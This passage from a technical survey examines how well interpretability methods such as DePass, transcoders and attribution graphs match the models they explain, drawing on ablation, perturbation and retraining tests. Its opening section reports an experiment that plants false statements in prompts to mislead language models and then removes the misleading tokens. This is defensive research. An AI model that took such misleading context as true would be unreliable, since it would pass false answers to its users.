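In another experiment, Hong and colleagues removed tokens to try to improve the models' answers. They put a false statement in front of each question, which made the models answer wrongly far more often, and then trained linear probes to detect untruthful content in the internal vectors. An earlier method, TACS (Truth-Aware Context Selection), deletes the tokens whose own vectors such a probe classifies as untruthful. DePass instead traces the untruthful signal back to the input tokens it came from, and Hong and colleagues deleted the main sources. Both methods deleted the same number of tokens. The table shows the percentage of correct answers with the false statement in place and after each kind of deletion.

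| Model | CounterFact, misled | TACS | DePass | TruthfulQA, misled | TACS | DePass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 10.2 | 25.7 | 43.1 | 33.1 | 43.6 | 46.5 |
| Llama-2-13B | 4.9 | 13.1 | 34.9 | 38.9 | 49.3 | 53.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.3 | 16.0 | 59.2 | 70.3 | 71.5 | 76.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 9.5 | 33.3 | 55.6 | 65.6 | 74.5 | 76.9 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 3.5 | 17.8 | 43.3 | 46.1 | 60.1 | 51.9 |
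| Qwen2-7B | 6.5 | 23.9 | 29.7 | 47.3 | 68.4 | 64.9 |

On CounterFact, DePass did better than TACS with every model. For Llama-3.1-8B, it nearly restored the 60.6% that the model scored with no false statement. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, TACS did better with both Qwen2 models. The two Qwen2 results don't fit Hong and colleagues' summary that DePass yields "stronger gains" than direct probing.

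Tracing a signal back to its source evidently finds the planted words more often than looking at where the signal shows up. This is the most practical result in the DePass paper, and it would be hard to explain if the scores were mostly noise, but it does not test their exact values. The false answer is a word or two in a short sentence, and deleting that whole sentence would restore the original question. Hong and colleagues also did not include a control that deletes the same number of tokens at random.

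### What a good ranking leaves open

When the model runs on a shortened prompt, it recomputes the attention patterns and normalization scales. A removal test therefore measures a token's total effect, including its influence through the patterns and scales that a decomposition freezes.

A decomposition that freezes attention patterns omits each token's effect on where heads attend, but a removal test reveals this only if the omission changes the ranking of tokens. Suppose token A adds 2 to the answer's logit through content that heads copy from it and another 3 by drawing attention to the right place, while token B adds 1 through copying. The decomposition attributes 2 to A and 1 to B, but removing them lowers the logit by 5 and 1 respectively. The decomposition ranks the tokens correctly and passes the test, although it misses most of A's effect. The ranking itself may be wrong on prompts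 where one token supplies the content and a different one directs the attention.

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency also don't test the size of the scores, because they depend only on the scores' order. Squaring a set of positive scores preserves their order, so it changes neither measure. Neither can therefore be used to check whether "France" contributed 5.06 logits to "Paris" rather than 2 or 10.

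Nor do these measures check signs, a gap that Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, set out to fill. Their test takes the token $x^*$ whose score $w(x^*)$ is largest in absolute value, removes it, and records the fall in the model's confidence,

$$\Delta C=p(\hat y\mid x)-p(\hat y\mid x\setminus x^*).$$

An explanation violates the test if $w(x^*)$ and $\Delta C$ have opposite signs. This means it marks its most important token as supporting the prediction when that token works against it, or the reverse.

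They applied the test to nine explanation methods on nine text and image datasets, and every method had some violations. On two models that answer questions about pictures, raw attention weights got the sign wrong about 40% of the time. Multiplying each attention weight by its gradient led to far fewer violations, yet raw attention did as well or better on the standard measures, including sufficiency. On one of the picture datasets, the violation rate was 40% for raw attention, 27% using only the sign of the gradient, and 6% using the full gradient, so the size of the gradient helps as well.

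Liu and colleagues suspect that the standard measures miss these errors because they remove many tokens at once. If the first token has the wrong sign and the next five have the right one, the average hides the mistake.

Their test was published before DecompX and DePass, but neither paper used it. It would also miss the worst sign errors of DePass's softmax rule, which concern inputs that suppress a neuron. Those inputs receive scores close to zero, and the test examines only the largest score.

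### Inputs unlike the training data

Deleting tokens often leaves text that no one would write. If the answer's probability then falls, the cause may be the missing information or just the broken sentence.

Modarressi and colleagues tried to limit this problem by replacing tokens with the [MASK] symbol instead of deleting them. That symbol appeared throughout BERT's training, but not in sentences that were mostly masks. For the Llama models, which have no such symbol, Hong and colleagues joined the remaining tokens into a new prompt.

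The DePass paper's own figures suggest how much damage deleting tokens does. On Known_1000, deleting the 10% of tokens that DePass ranked lowest changed Llama-2-7B-chat's probability of the right answer by 43.5% on average, more than half of the 80.8% change from deleting the top 10%. DePass may often rank an important token last, or any deletion may do harm. For example, without its last word, "The capital of France is" no longer calls for "Paris" as the next word, whatever the model knows about France. The test can't distinguish these explanations. Broken prompts also help explain why keeping the right tokens scored so poorly on sufficiency.

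One remedy is to train a model on the damaged inputs, so that they are no longer unfamiliar. The computer-vision method ROAR ("remove and retrain") masks the allegedly important features throughout the dataset, trains a new model, and checks whether it does worse than one trained with random features masked. But if a review contains both "great" and "I really liked it", masking "great" changes little, because the new model learns to use the other phrase. The explanation then looks wrong even if the original model relied on "great" alone.

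Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, solved this with Recursive ROAR, which recomputes the importance scores after each round of masking. Once "great" is gone, a good method should rank "liked" highly, and the next round masks it. To score a method, they plot the model's performance against the share of tokens masked and measure the area by which this curve falls below the curve for random masking. They express that area as a percentage of the largest possible area, so a score of zero means the method does no better than random.

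The results depended heavily on the task and the model. For RoBERTa, integrated gradients was the best method on SNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, with a score of 57%. On bAbI-3, a synthetic question-answering task, it scored −28%, while the plain gradient scored 34%. So although DecompX outperformed other methods on four classification datasets, it might not do so on others.

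As Madsen and colleagues acknowledge, retraining evaluates a type of model rather than one trained network, whereas a decomposition describes one network's computation on one prompt. Retraining also takes a lot of compute, since every masking level requires a new model. And masking can leak the label. If the method masks "bad" in negative reviews because it explains the negative label, then any review that still contains "bad" is probably positive, and the new model can learn this.

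In their third test, Modarressi and colleagues also trained a new BERT, using only the top 20% of tokens in single sentences or the top 40% in sentence pairs. On SST-2, the new model scored 92.2% with DecompX's tokens, 88.3% with ALTI's and 64.6% with those from integrated gradients. Leakage may have helped DecompX. When a classifier labels a mixed review negative, DecompX selects the words that support "negative", so the new model is trained only on those. An unsigned method may keep words from both sides, which makes the new model's task harder.

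### When other components compensate

Removing a head or neuron has a further complication. Later parts of the network may respond to the loss and make up for some of it. Researchers call this self-repair, and Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured it on ordinary text in several families of models. They replaced one head's output with its output on an unrelated text and compared two numbers. One is the change in the head's direct effect, meaning what direct logit attribution credits to it. The other is the change in the correct token's logit when the rest of the model runs normally:

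$$\text{self-repair}=\Delta\text{logit}-\Delta\text{direct effect}.$$

If a head contributed 0.5 directly and replacing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the model has repaired 0.3.

Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was partial, and the amount varied so much from token to token that for some heads the direct effect hardly predicted the result of ablation. Sometimes the repair exceeded the loss, and the model did better without the head.

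Rushing and Nanda traced part of the repair to the final normalization scale, which usually shrinks when a head is removed and so enlarges everything else. They estimated this effect at roughly 30% of a head's direct effect, but cautioned that the figure indicates a tendency more than a precise size. The results depend heavily on the kind of ablation. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where it contributed most, the scale shrank in 91% of cases when they substituted the head's output from another text, and in every case when they set the output to zero. Zeroing another head's output often raised the correct token's logit, even though that head had been supporting the token.

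Hong and colleagues silenced heads by zeroing them. Rushing and Nanda advise against zeroing and suggest freezing LayerNorm during an ablation as an alternative. But in a test of frozen decompositions, freezing LayerNorm brings the experiment closer to what the decomposition assumes, so agreement between the two is weaker evidence about the unmodified model.

Some neurons also contribute to self-repair because they normally cancel part of what earlier components write. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron, activated by that head, subtracts 0.7. Removing the head also turns off the neuron, so the logit falls by only 0.3, whereas direct logit attribution gives the head 1. A method that carries components through the MLP gets closer to the ablation result. DecompX's slope rule, for example, also assigns the neuron's −0.7 to the head, because the head supplied the neuron's whole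 input, so the head's total share is 0.3.

Backup components are harder to account for. In GPT-2 Small, three attention heads, called name movers, copy the right name to the end of an IOI prompt. The model prefers the right name over the wrong one by 2.57 logits. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) reports that removing all three heads lowers this preference by only 0.28, because eight backup heads take over. When the researchers also held the responding heads at their outputs from the intact run, the preference fell sharply. A frozen decomposition resembles that second experiment because it describes the backups as they were in the intact run. It would therefore give the name movers a large share of the preference, while ablation alone makes them look nearly irrelevant.

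The decomposition may not be at fault here. The name movers did write the answer on the intact run, so attributing a large share to them is correct if faithfulness means agreement with how the model produced its output, as Jacovi and Goldberg define it. Ablation instead tests whether the model would have produced the answer without them. Backups also affect tests that remove groups of heads. A ranking from the intact run will place the backups low, so they can compensate when the top heads are removed, and a correct ranking gets a poor score for comprehensiveness.

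Rushing and Nanda think this rarely prevents researchers from finding the important components, because a few matter far more than the rest and would still rank highest even with a large fractional error in their measured effect. Components near the cut-off are more likely to be misclassified.

More recent work suggests that compensation happens all the time, not only after damage. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that a compensating component always responds to an earlier one with a fixed strength. If the response is negative, the component already opposes the earlier one, and ablating the earlier one removes that opposition. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what successive layers add to the residual stream in seven families of models. In five of them, including Llama 3 and Qwen2, each layer tends to add a vector that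 partly opposes the one added by the previous layer. The average cosine similarity was about −0.2, whereas unrelated vectors with that many dimensions would average almost exactly zero. GPT-2 and Phi showed no such pattern.

The opposition also depends on the earlier layer's output. The next layer opposed that output more strongly when Patrawala and colleagues doubled it, and often wrote in the *same* direction as the missing vector when they removed it, partly replacing it. They caution that such extreme changes put the model in states that never occur in normal use, and that other kinds of self-repair may contribute. Even so, removing a component from Llama 3 probably changes how the next layer processes everything that remains.

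### How the details of an ablation change the score

Researchers also use removal tests to judge circuits, small subnetworks that supposedly carry out a task. They ablate everything outside the circuit and measure how much of the model's performance survives, to test whether the circuit's components are sufficient for the task. "Interpretability in the Wild" reports that the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit in GPT-2 Small preserved 87% of the full model's logit difference between the two names in the prompt.

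That number depends on choices that have little to do with the circuit. The 87% comes from ablating whole heads outside the circuit. But the circuit's definition also specifies which connections between heads matter, and ablating all other connections gives close to 150%, which would mean the circuit does the task better than the full model. On some single prompts the figure exceeds 10,000%. Averaging the ratio over prompts instead of dividing one average by another also changes the result substantially. The original test replaced each ablated head's output with its mean over other prompts. The score rises with the number of prompts in that mean, and only about four are needed to reproduce the 87%.

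The result of such a test can depend entirely on the replacement values. Researchers found a circuit in Pythia-2.8B that recalls which sport an athlete plays. It worked when they replaced everything outside it with average values, but its accuracy dropped to zero when they used values from another randomly chosen prompt, probably because those values push the model towards the other athlete's sport.

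The choice of replacement also affects what an ablation measures. Setting heads' outputs to zero on IOI prompts removes everything they contribute on every such prompt, including any signal that the next word should be a name. Replacing the outputs with their average over similar prompts keeps that signal and removes only the information about which name it should be. The DePass tests on heads used zeros, so part of the fall in accuracy may come from losing such general signals. The comparison used the same ablation for every ranking, but a different ablation might have put the rankings in a different order.

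Wu and Barez (2026), in *Query Circuits*, address one source of this instability, the scoring formula. Let $L$ measure how strongly the model prefers the right answer. Let $M(q)$ be the model on the original question, $M(q')$ the model on a version with the key information altered, and $C(q)$ the circuit on the original question. The usual score is the fraction of the gap between the two versions that the circuit recovers,

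$$\frac{L(C(q))-L(M(q'))}{L(M(q))-L(M(q'))}.$$

The usual faithfulness score becomes unstable when the model's preference for the right answer differs little between the original and altered inputs. On one multiple-choice question, that preference was −0.04 on the original and −0.16 on the altered version, while the circuit's was +0.10. The circuit scored 2.15, although it favoured the right answer and the model did not.

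Their replacement, Normalized Deviation Faithfulness (NDF), measures the distance between circuit and model and caps it at the size of the gap:

$$\mathrm{NDF}=1-\min\left(\left|\frac{L(M(q))-L(C(q))}{L(M(q))-L(M(q'))}\right|,\,1\right).$$

NDF lies between 0 and 1, and it penalizes a circuit as much for outperforming the full network as for falling short of it. The circuit in the example scores 0. The absolute value is appropriate for measuring sufficiency, because a part of the network that outperforms the whole does not reproduce what the whole does. But in DePass's comprehensiveness score, the absolute value makes a failure count as a success.

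Wu and Barez found that circuits with 1.3% of the connections in Llama-3.2-1B reached an average NDF of about 0.6 on questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. A standard method needed about 52% of the connections to reach that level. Part of the improvement comes from selection. For each question, Wu and Barez built ten circuits, one from the original wording and nine from paraphrases, and kept the one with the highest NDF. Choosing the best of ten by the same score that is reported raises the average even if the circuits differ only by luck.

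To check the score against a separate outcome, they took 32 sentences where GPT-2 Small showed a strong gender bias and used the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring circuits to locate gender-related features. Switching off the features found with the highest-scoring circuits reduced the bias by 0.81 logits on average, compared with 0.23 for the lowest-scoring circuits. NDF still depends on the altered question $q'$, which supplies both the replacement values for the ablated connections and the gap in the denominator, so a different alteration can give the same circuit a different score.

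## Transcoder replacement models and their perturbation tests

The features in an attribution graph belong to a transcoder, a second network that researchers train to imitate the model's MLPs, whereas ablation tests remove tokens, heads and neurons from the model itself. A transcoder can produce the right outputs by a different mechanism, so a test of an attribution graph has to compare how the two networks respond to internal changes.

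### Replacing neurons with features

A neuron in a language model often responds to many unrelated things, which makes a graph of neurons hard to read. A transcoder has many more features than the MLP has neurons, and its training penalizes it for using many at once. A typical feature is therefore inactive on most text. Ideally, it responds to something a person can name, such as the word "digital" or a sum that ends in 5.

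A per-layer transcoder reads the input of one MLP and predicts that MLP's output. Ameisen and colleagues mainly use a cross-layer transcoder, whose features read at one layer but write to that layer and all later ones. If $x^{\ell}$ is the vector that the features of layer $\ell$ read, $a^{\ell}$ their activations and $\hat y^{\ell}$ the predicted output of that layer's MLP, then

$$a^{\ell}=\mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{enc}^{\ell}x^{\ell}),\qquad \hat y^{\ell}=\sum_{\ell'\le\ell}W_{dec}^{\ell'\to\ell}\,a^{\ell'} .$$

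JumpReLU passes a number on unchanged if it exceeds a learned threshold and outputs zero otherwise. Training minimizes the squared error of the predictions plus a sparsity penalty,

$$\lambda\sum_{\ell}\sum_i \tanh\!\big(c\,\lVert W_{dec,i}^{\ell}\rVert\,a_i^{\ell}\big),$$

where $i$ counts the features in a layer and $\lambda$ and $c$ are constants that the researchers choose. The vector $W_{dec,i}^{\ell}$ consists of everything the feature writes to all its layers, joined end to end, so each feature pays for one combined length. That detail affects faithfulness, as a toy model below shows.

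Ameisen and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders for their 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic. The largest one for the research model had 10 million features, of which 88 were active per token on average, and a normalized reconstruction error of about 11.5%. One for Haiku had 30 million features, of which 235 were active per token, and an error of 21.7%.

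### The local replacement model

The most direct way to use a transcoder is to replace every MLP with it and run the network. Each layer receives slightly wrong inputs from the layers before it, and the errors compound. Ameisen and colleagues tested this on an 18-layer model, using prompts where the original model predicted the correct token with less than 80% probability. With the largest transcoder, the replacement model's top token matched the original's on 50% of these prompts. The two networks would probably agree more often on the easy tokens that this selection leaves out.

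To explain a particular prompt, researchers build a local replacement model whose output matches the original model's on that prompt. They run the original model on the prompt and record its attention patterns, its normalization scales, and the difference between each MLP's output and the transcoder's prediction. The local replacement model uses the transcoder in place of the MLPs, adds each recorded difference back as a constant error term, and holds the attention patterns and normalization scales at their recorded values.

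On that prompt, the local replacement model exactly reproduces all the original model's activations and logits. It would do so even with an untrained transcoder, because the error terms would supply the MLPs' entire output. Ameisen and colleagues compare the construction to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point and may diverge from it elsewhere. They state that exact agreement on the prompt does not guarantee that the two models use the same mechanisms.

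The local replacement model freezes the error terms, as well as the attention patterns and normalization scales. In the original model, a change in an early layer alters the transcoder's errors in later layers.

### How an attribution graph assigns its edges

The only nonlinear steps left in the local replacement model are the features' own thresholds. Everything between one feature and the next is linear. For a source feature $s$ at layer $\ell_s$ and position $c_s$, and a target feature $t$ at layer $\ell_t$ and position $c_t$, the edge is

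$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\sum_{\ell_s\le\ell<\ell_t}\big(W_{dec,s}^{\ell_s\to\ell}\big)^{\top}J^{\blacktriangledown}_{c_s,\ell\to c_t,\ell_t}\,W_{enc,t}^{\ell_t}.$$

The sum runs over the layers that the source writes to before the target reads. $J^{\blacktriangledown}$ is a Jacobian of the original model with a stop-gradient on the MLP outputs, attention patterns and normalization scales. Golden used the same operation, called "detach", but froze only part of each MLP and let derivatives pass through the rest. Here the MLP outputs are constants, so $J^{\blacktriangledown}$ contains only paths through the residual stream and the heads' OV circuits, with each step through a head weighted by its recorded attention.

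For example, Ameisen and colleagues study the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the 18-layer model completes with "DAG". Suppose a feature for "Digital" has an activation of 4, and one head at the end of the prompt gives that position an attention weight of 0.5. Suppose also that each unit the head copies adds 0.8 to the pre-activation of a feature that promotes words starting with D. The edge from the "Digital" feature to the D feature is then 4 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 1.6. If the D feature's pre-activation is 2, the remaining 0.4 comes from other features, token vectors and error terms.

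The incoming edges always sum to the target's pre-activation. When the pre-activation exceeds the threshold, JumpReLU passes it on unchanged, so the edges also sum to the activation. Attribution graphs therefore don't require a choice between the slope rule and the softmax rule at the MLP. However, no edge passes through another feature, so a reader has to chain edges together to trace a path from a word in the prompt to the answer.

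To measure influence along such chains, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and scale each node's incoming edges so that they sum to 1. If $\tilde A$ is the resulting matrix, the influence over paths of every length is

$$B=\tilde A+\tilde A^2+\tilde A^3+\cdots=(I-\tilde A)^{-1}-I .$$

Like attention rollout, this calculation ignores signs, so two paths that cancel each other both count as influential. The signed edges remain in the graph, but pruning uses the influence scores to select which nodes to keep, and it typically removes about nine nodes in ten.

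### Scores for what the transcoder misses

The error terms appear in the graph as nodes without incoming edges, so any explanation that reaches one stops there. When a request for malware was written with scrambled spelling and capitals, nearly every node over the scrambled words was an error node, so the graph could not trace the features behind Haiku's refusal to their source.

Two scores measure how much a graph depends on error nodes. The graph completeness score is the average share of a node's inputs that does not come directly from error nodes, with each node weighted by its influence on the output. The replacement score is stricter, counting only the share of influence that can be traced all the way back to the tokens. Both differ from completeness in the sense of contributions adding up to an exact sum, which attribution graphs always satisfy. In an example graph for "Examiner interviews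 are available via", which the model completes with "telephone", the cross-layer transcoder has a graph completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. Per-layer transcoders score 0.78 and 0.37.

The two kinds of transcoder have almost the same first score, but their replacement scores are far apart. Path length could account for most of that gap. If every node gets 80% of its inputs from non-error nodes, 64% of the influence survives two steps without meeting an error node, and 41% survives four. For another prompt, Ameisen and colleagues report average path lengths of 2.3 with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with per-layer ones. Raising each first score to the power of the matching path length gives 0.80^2.3 = 0.60 for the cross-layer transcoder and 0.78^3.7 = 0.40 for the per-layer ones, close to the actual replacement scores. A cross-layer transcoder can therefore have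 a higher replacement score because its paths are shorter, whether or not the model itself takes few steps.

Different measures of fit can also disagree. In a multi-laboratory replication report, Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and their co-authors describe an attempt to fine-tune GPT-2 transcoders so that the full replacement model's predictions came closer to the original model's. The KL divergence, which measures the difference between two sets of predicted probabilities, fell from 0.33 to 0.20. The replacement score should have risen if both measured the same kind of quality, but it fell from 0.723 to 0.705. The researchers also found that cross-layer transcoders generally outperformed per-layer ones on replacement score, even with equal numbers of parameters.

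### Perturbing the original model

All these scores are computed on unperturbed networks. In a perturbation test, Ameisen and colleagues change a feature's activation and compute the transcoder's resulting output in a chosen range of layers. They fix the original model's MLP outputs in that range to match, then run the later layers with attention patterns held at their recorded values.

One case study is the prompt "calc: 36+59=" in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The graph shows one pathway for the last digit of the sum and others for its approximate size. When the researchers reversed the sign of the features for a number ending in 6, Haiku confidently answered 98 instead of 95. The size was still about right, and the last digit was the one that 9 + 9 would give. But reversing the features for a number ending in 9 produced 91, while the same reasoning would predict 92. The researchers warn against reading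 too much into such matches.

The experiment supports the claim of separate pathways but is a coarse test. Ameisen and colleagues usually perturb whole groups of features, check the direction of the effects, and report the layer range with the largest effect. Setting features to zero often changes the output too little, so they set them to negative multiples of their original values instead. They suspect this is necessary because the features capture only part of the mechanism.

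A more systematic test ablated every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and compared each downstream feature's change, relative to its original activation, with the influence that the graph assigned to the pair. The Spearman correlation, which compares rankings, was 0.72. A feature's influence over all paths also predicted its effect on the output better than its activation or its direct edge to the answer did.

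A correlation of 0.72 is good evidence that the graphs identify which features matter to which others. It is little evidence about the sizes of the effects and none about their signs, because influence is unsigned and the comparison uses absolute values of the measured effects. Some of the agreement is also to be expected, since experiments of this kind almost have to confirm direct edges.

#### Comparing the two networks layer by layer

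The broadest test perturbs the local replacement model and the original model in the same way and compares the resulting changes at every later layer. Ameisen and colleagues tried three kinds of perturbation at single token positions: random directions, the directions that features read, and changes to the activations of earlier features. One layer after the perturbation, the two models' responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized squared error of about 0.4. In a more detailed breakdown for the largest transcoder, the similarity was between 0.6 and 0.8, depending on the layer and the perturbation.

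These two numbers are consistent, because two vectors of equal length with a cosine similarity of 0.8 have a normalized squared difference of 2 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.4. An error in direction alone could therefore explain the whole error at a distance of one layer. Over more layers, the direction gradually gets less accurate and the magnitude can be very inaccurate, which Ameisen and colleagues suspect is due to the frozen normalization scales. An overshoot of 20% per layer would compound to a factor of about six over ten layers.

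For this comparison, they also froze the attention patterns in the original model, so the test can detect errors from the transcoder, the error terms and the normalization scales, but not errors from freezing attention. Agreement with the unmodified model could well be lower than 0.8.

Larger transcoders reconstruct the MLPs more accurately, but their responses to perturbations had larger errors in size and showed signs of slightly larger errors in direction. Per-layer transcoders had a far lower replacement score than cross-layer ones but about the same cosine similarity. Their squared error was lower one layer after the perturbation, although in the largest versions the errors then built up slightly faster.

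Graphs of other kinds of features also predict the direction of an effect more reliably than its size. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) uses sparse autoencoders, which decompose the vector at one place in the model instead of imitating an MLP. In 36,000 interventions on the strongest edges of its graphs, nearly every effect had the predicted sign, but the correlation between edge weights and effects fell as conversations grew from two turns to six.

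### A transcoder that memorizes

Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, shows how a transcoder can fit its training data by a mechanism that the original network doesn't have. The original network takes the absolute value of each input separately, using two ReLU neurons per input:

$$y_i=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i).$$

When trained on random inputs, which can be mostly zeros, a transcoder learns almost exactly these neurons. Olah then repeated one input, $p=(1,1,1,0,0,\ldots)$, in the training data. When $p$ made up 5% of the data, the transcoder learned an additional feature, $p\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(\lambda\,p\cdot x-b)$, which activates on $p$ and outputs $p$. The features for the first three input entries also shifted so that they no longer responded to $p$.

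The sparsity penalty explains this, because the faithful solution needs three active features on $p$, while the memorizing feature produces the same output alone. Olah found that memorization depended on the product of $p$'s frequency and the strength of the penalty.

For example, if $\lambda=1$ and $b=2$, the memorizing feature's pre-activation on $p$ is 3 − 2 = 1, and its output is correct. The graph would attribute each of the three outputs equally to all three inputs, although the original network computes each output from only one input. If the first input falls to 0.9, the original network outputs (0.9, 1, 1), while the memorizing feature outputs (0.9, 0.9, 0.9). If the first input falls to zero, the original network outputs (0, 1, 1), while the feature switches off and outputs (0, 0, 0). A perturbation test can detect these differences, which no measurement of fit on $p$ can reveal.

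The Jacobians of the two networks differ in the same way. At $p$, each output of the original network changes only with its own input, but with the memorizing feature each output changes with all three. Olah therefore added a penalty on the difference between the two Jacobians. Computing the full difference would take too much compute in a large model, but multiplying both matrices by a random vector and comparing the results gives the same penalty on average. In the toy problem, the penalty removed the memorizing feature and left the others slightly distorted.

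Olah asks readers to treat the note like preliminary experiments shown at a lab meeting. Training could lower the penalty without achieving its purpose, by producing features that have large weights but are barely active. He also thinks that matching a real model's Jacobian perfectly would be the wrong target, because neurons that take part in several features at once add small, irrelevant terms to it.

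#### Jacobians of real transcoders

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, measured this agreement in published transcoders. In Gemma 3 4B, an open model from Google, the cosine similarity between the transcoder's Jacobian and the MLP's was about 0.3. The memorizing feature in Olah's toy model would have a cosine similarity of 0.58 at $p$, counting only the three inputs involved. The comparison is rough, since a real MLP has thousands of inputs and Olah expects some mismatch there, but 0.3 is still far below the 1 that a faithful copy would have.

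Nearly all the agreement came from what Shabalin and Piotrowski call neuron features, whose input and output directions both closely match those of a single neuron. These features alone gave the same similarity of about 0.3, while the others alone gave about 0.05. In the later layers of 13 published transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, neuron features made up around half of all feature activations. When Shabalin and Piotrowski retrained a transcoder from a different random start, most of the features that reappeared were neuron features.

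If a transcoder's most faithful features are copies of neurons, researchers could build graphs from neurons instead. Ameisen and colleagues had found that neurons were worse than transcoders at both reconstructing MLP outputs and preserving the model's predictions. Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most active neurons and trained a linear correction of their combined output. This version reconstructed MLP outputs less accurately than transcoders did but preserved the model's predictions better. Transcoders still captured common two-word phrases that single neurons didn't. The best transcoder feature responded most strongly to the phrase itself for 76% of the phrases tested, while the best neuron did so for almost none.

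Shabalin and Piotrowski tested only small changes to the MLP's input, and they note that they did not study agreement under interventions. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) provides more encouraging evidence from a model whose MLP output is, by design, a sum of a few known vectors. The average cosine similarity between learned features and those vectors was 53% higher for a transcoder than for a sparse autoencoder, though a model with so few active parts is probably an easy case.

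### Two steps turned into one

Olah argues that a transcoder can diverge from the original model only to a limited extent, because it has to match the model's state after every layer with a single nonlinear step. A cross-layer transcoder is less constrained, because its features can read at layer 1 and write what the MLP in layer 10 would have written, even though the original model took several nonlinear steps to compute it.

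*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a 2026 paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, demonstrates the problem with a circuit whose every step is known. The network takes four inputs, each −1 or 1, and checks whether $a$ differs from $b$ and $c$ differs from $d$. Its first layer has four neurons,

$$e=\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b-1),\quad f=\mathrm{ReLU}(b-a-1),\quad g=\mathrm{ReLU}(c-d-1),\quad h=\mathrm{ReLU}(d-c-1),$$

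and its second layer has one, $i=\mathrm{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$. If $a=1$ and $b=-1$, then $e=1$. The final neuron outputs 1 only when both pairs differ.

The researchers trained both kinds of transcoder on all 16 possible inputs, and both reconstructed the network perfectly. The per-layer transcoder's second layer read the intermediate values $e$ to $h$, as the network does. The cross-layer transcoder used no second-layer features. Instead, eight features in its first layer worked as a lookup table: four detected the input combinations that make the answer true, and four detected a pair that did not differ. The eight features wrote the intermediate values and the final answer in parallel, so the graph has edges from the inputs to the answer but none from the intermediate values to the answer.

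The lookup table misdescribes this network, even though a single-layer network could compute the same function. If $e$ to $h$ are set to zero between the layers, the network's final neuron stops firing, but the cross-layer transcoder's first-layer features still write the answer. This difference matters to anyone using a graph to find out whether a model computed an intermediate step or looked the answer up. Testing inputs between −1 and 1 might also distinguish the table from the network, since a table fitted to 16 points need not match the network elsewhere.

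The sparsity penalty encourages the shortcut. Suppose an active feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of two layers. The concatenated vector has length $\sqrt2$ (about 1.41), while two separate features would have a combined length of 2. Over nine layers, the lengths are 3 and 9, and the tanh in the penalty further reduces the contribution of long vectors. Once a first-layer feature is active, having it write to later layers adds less to the penalty than activating new features there. One practitioner tried to remedy this on Qwen 3 by penalizing each layer's vector separately, but saw little change in how unevenly the active features spread over the layers.

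#### Evidence from language models

The researchers predicted that cross-layer transcoders in real models would rely too heavily on early layers. They trained cross-layer and per-layer transcoders on GPT-2 Small. The cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in its first layer as in later ones, while the per-layer transcoders had similar numbers in every layer. In Gemma 2 2B, nearly all of the contribution to the top prediction in cross-layer graphs came from features in the first two layers, while contributions in per-layer graphs were spread evenly across layers.

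Their most concrete example is the MIT software licence, which contains the phrase "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell". The per-layer graph for "sell" shows features for selling and features for lists of present-tense verbs. The verb features responded to 11 of 20 new prompts with such lists and to none of 20 control prompts. Suppressing them changed "sell" to "selling" and had a similar effect on an invented licence. The cross-layer graph has no counterpart to these features and suggests that Gemma simply memorized the text.

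The steering results are strong evidence that the verb features play a part in the model. They do not establish the rest of the per-layer graph, and the researchers acknowledge that Gemma may use a lookup table, in which case some of the intermediate structure in the graph would be an artifact of the per-layer transcoders. The two kinds of transcoder also came from different projects, so this cross-layer transcoder may just be a weak one. So far, the evidence from real models is only suggestive.

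Other results are mixed. Lindsey and colleagues mention that in their training runs the number of active features generally rose with depth and dropped sharply only in the last few layers, so features don't inevitably crowd into the first layer. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that in two published cross-layer transcoders, the more a feature wrote to later layers, the less it resembled any neuron. They consider this preliminary evidence that the cross-layer connections are unfaithful.

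Ameisen and colleagues had already noticed a case where the cross-layer graph may be unfaithful. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph contains a path through seven successive Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer graph reduces to features in layer 1. If each layer only passes the same information along, the shorter graph is easier to read and loses nothing. But the per-layer graph also shows Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other from layer to layer. The researchers note that if the model does this too, the cross-layer graph is unfaithful because it omits the reinforcement.

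### Features that a change switches on or off

An attribution graph normally contains only the features active on the prompt. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for "can't answer" are active by default, and features for well-known people suppress them. On a question about Michael Jordan, the suppressed features are missing from the graph, although their inactivity is part of why Haiku answers. Silenced neurons pose the same problem. Ameisen and colleagues found the suppressed features by comparing such prompts with ones about an invented "Michael Batkin".

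Perturbations can also change which features are active. The local replacement model can account for this because its features still have thresholds, but a precomputed graph cannot. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, measured the consequences for sparse autoencoders that keep only a fixed number of the highest-scoring features. Setting one feature to zero changed which features were active at the next layer in 74% to 89% of cases. In one pair of layers in Pythia-70M, a small open model, the median error of the predicted change was 0.74 times the size of the true change. When Li applied the predicted change to the scores of all features and reselected the highest, the error fell to 0.12.

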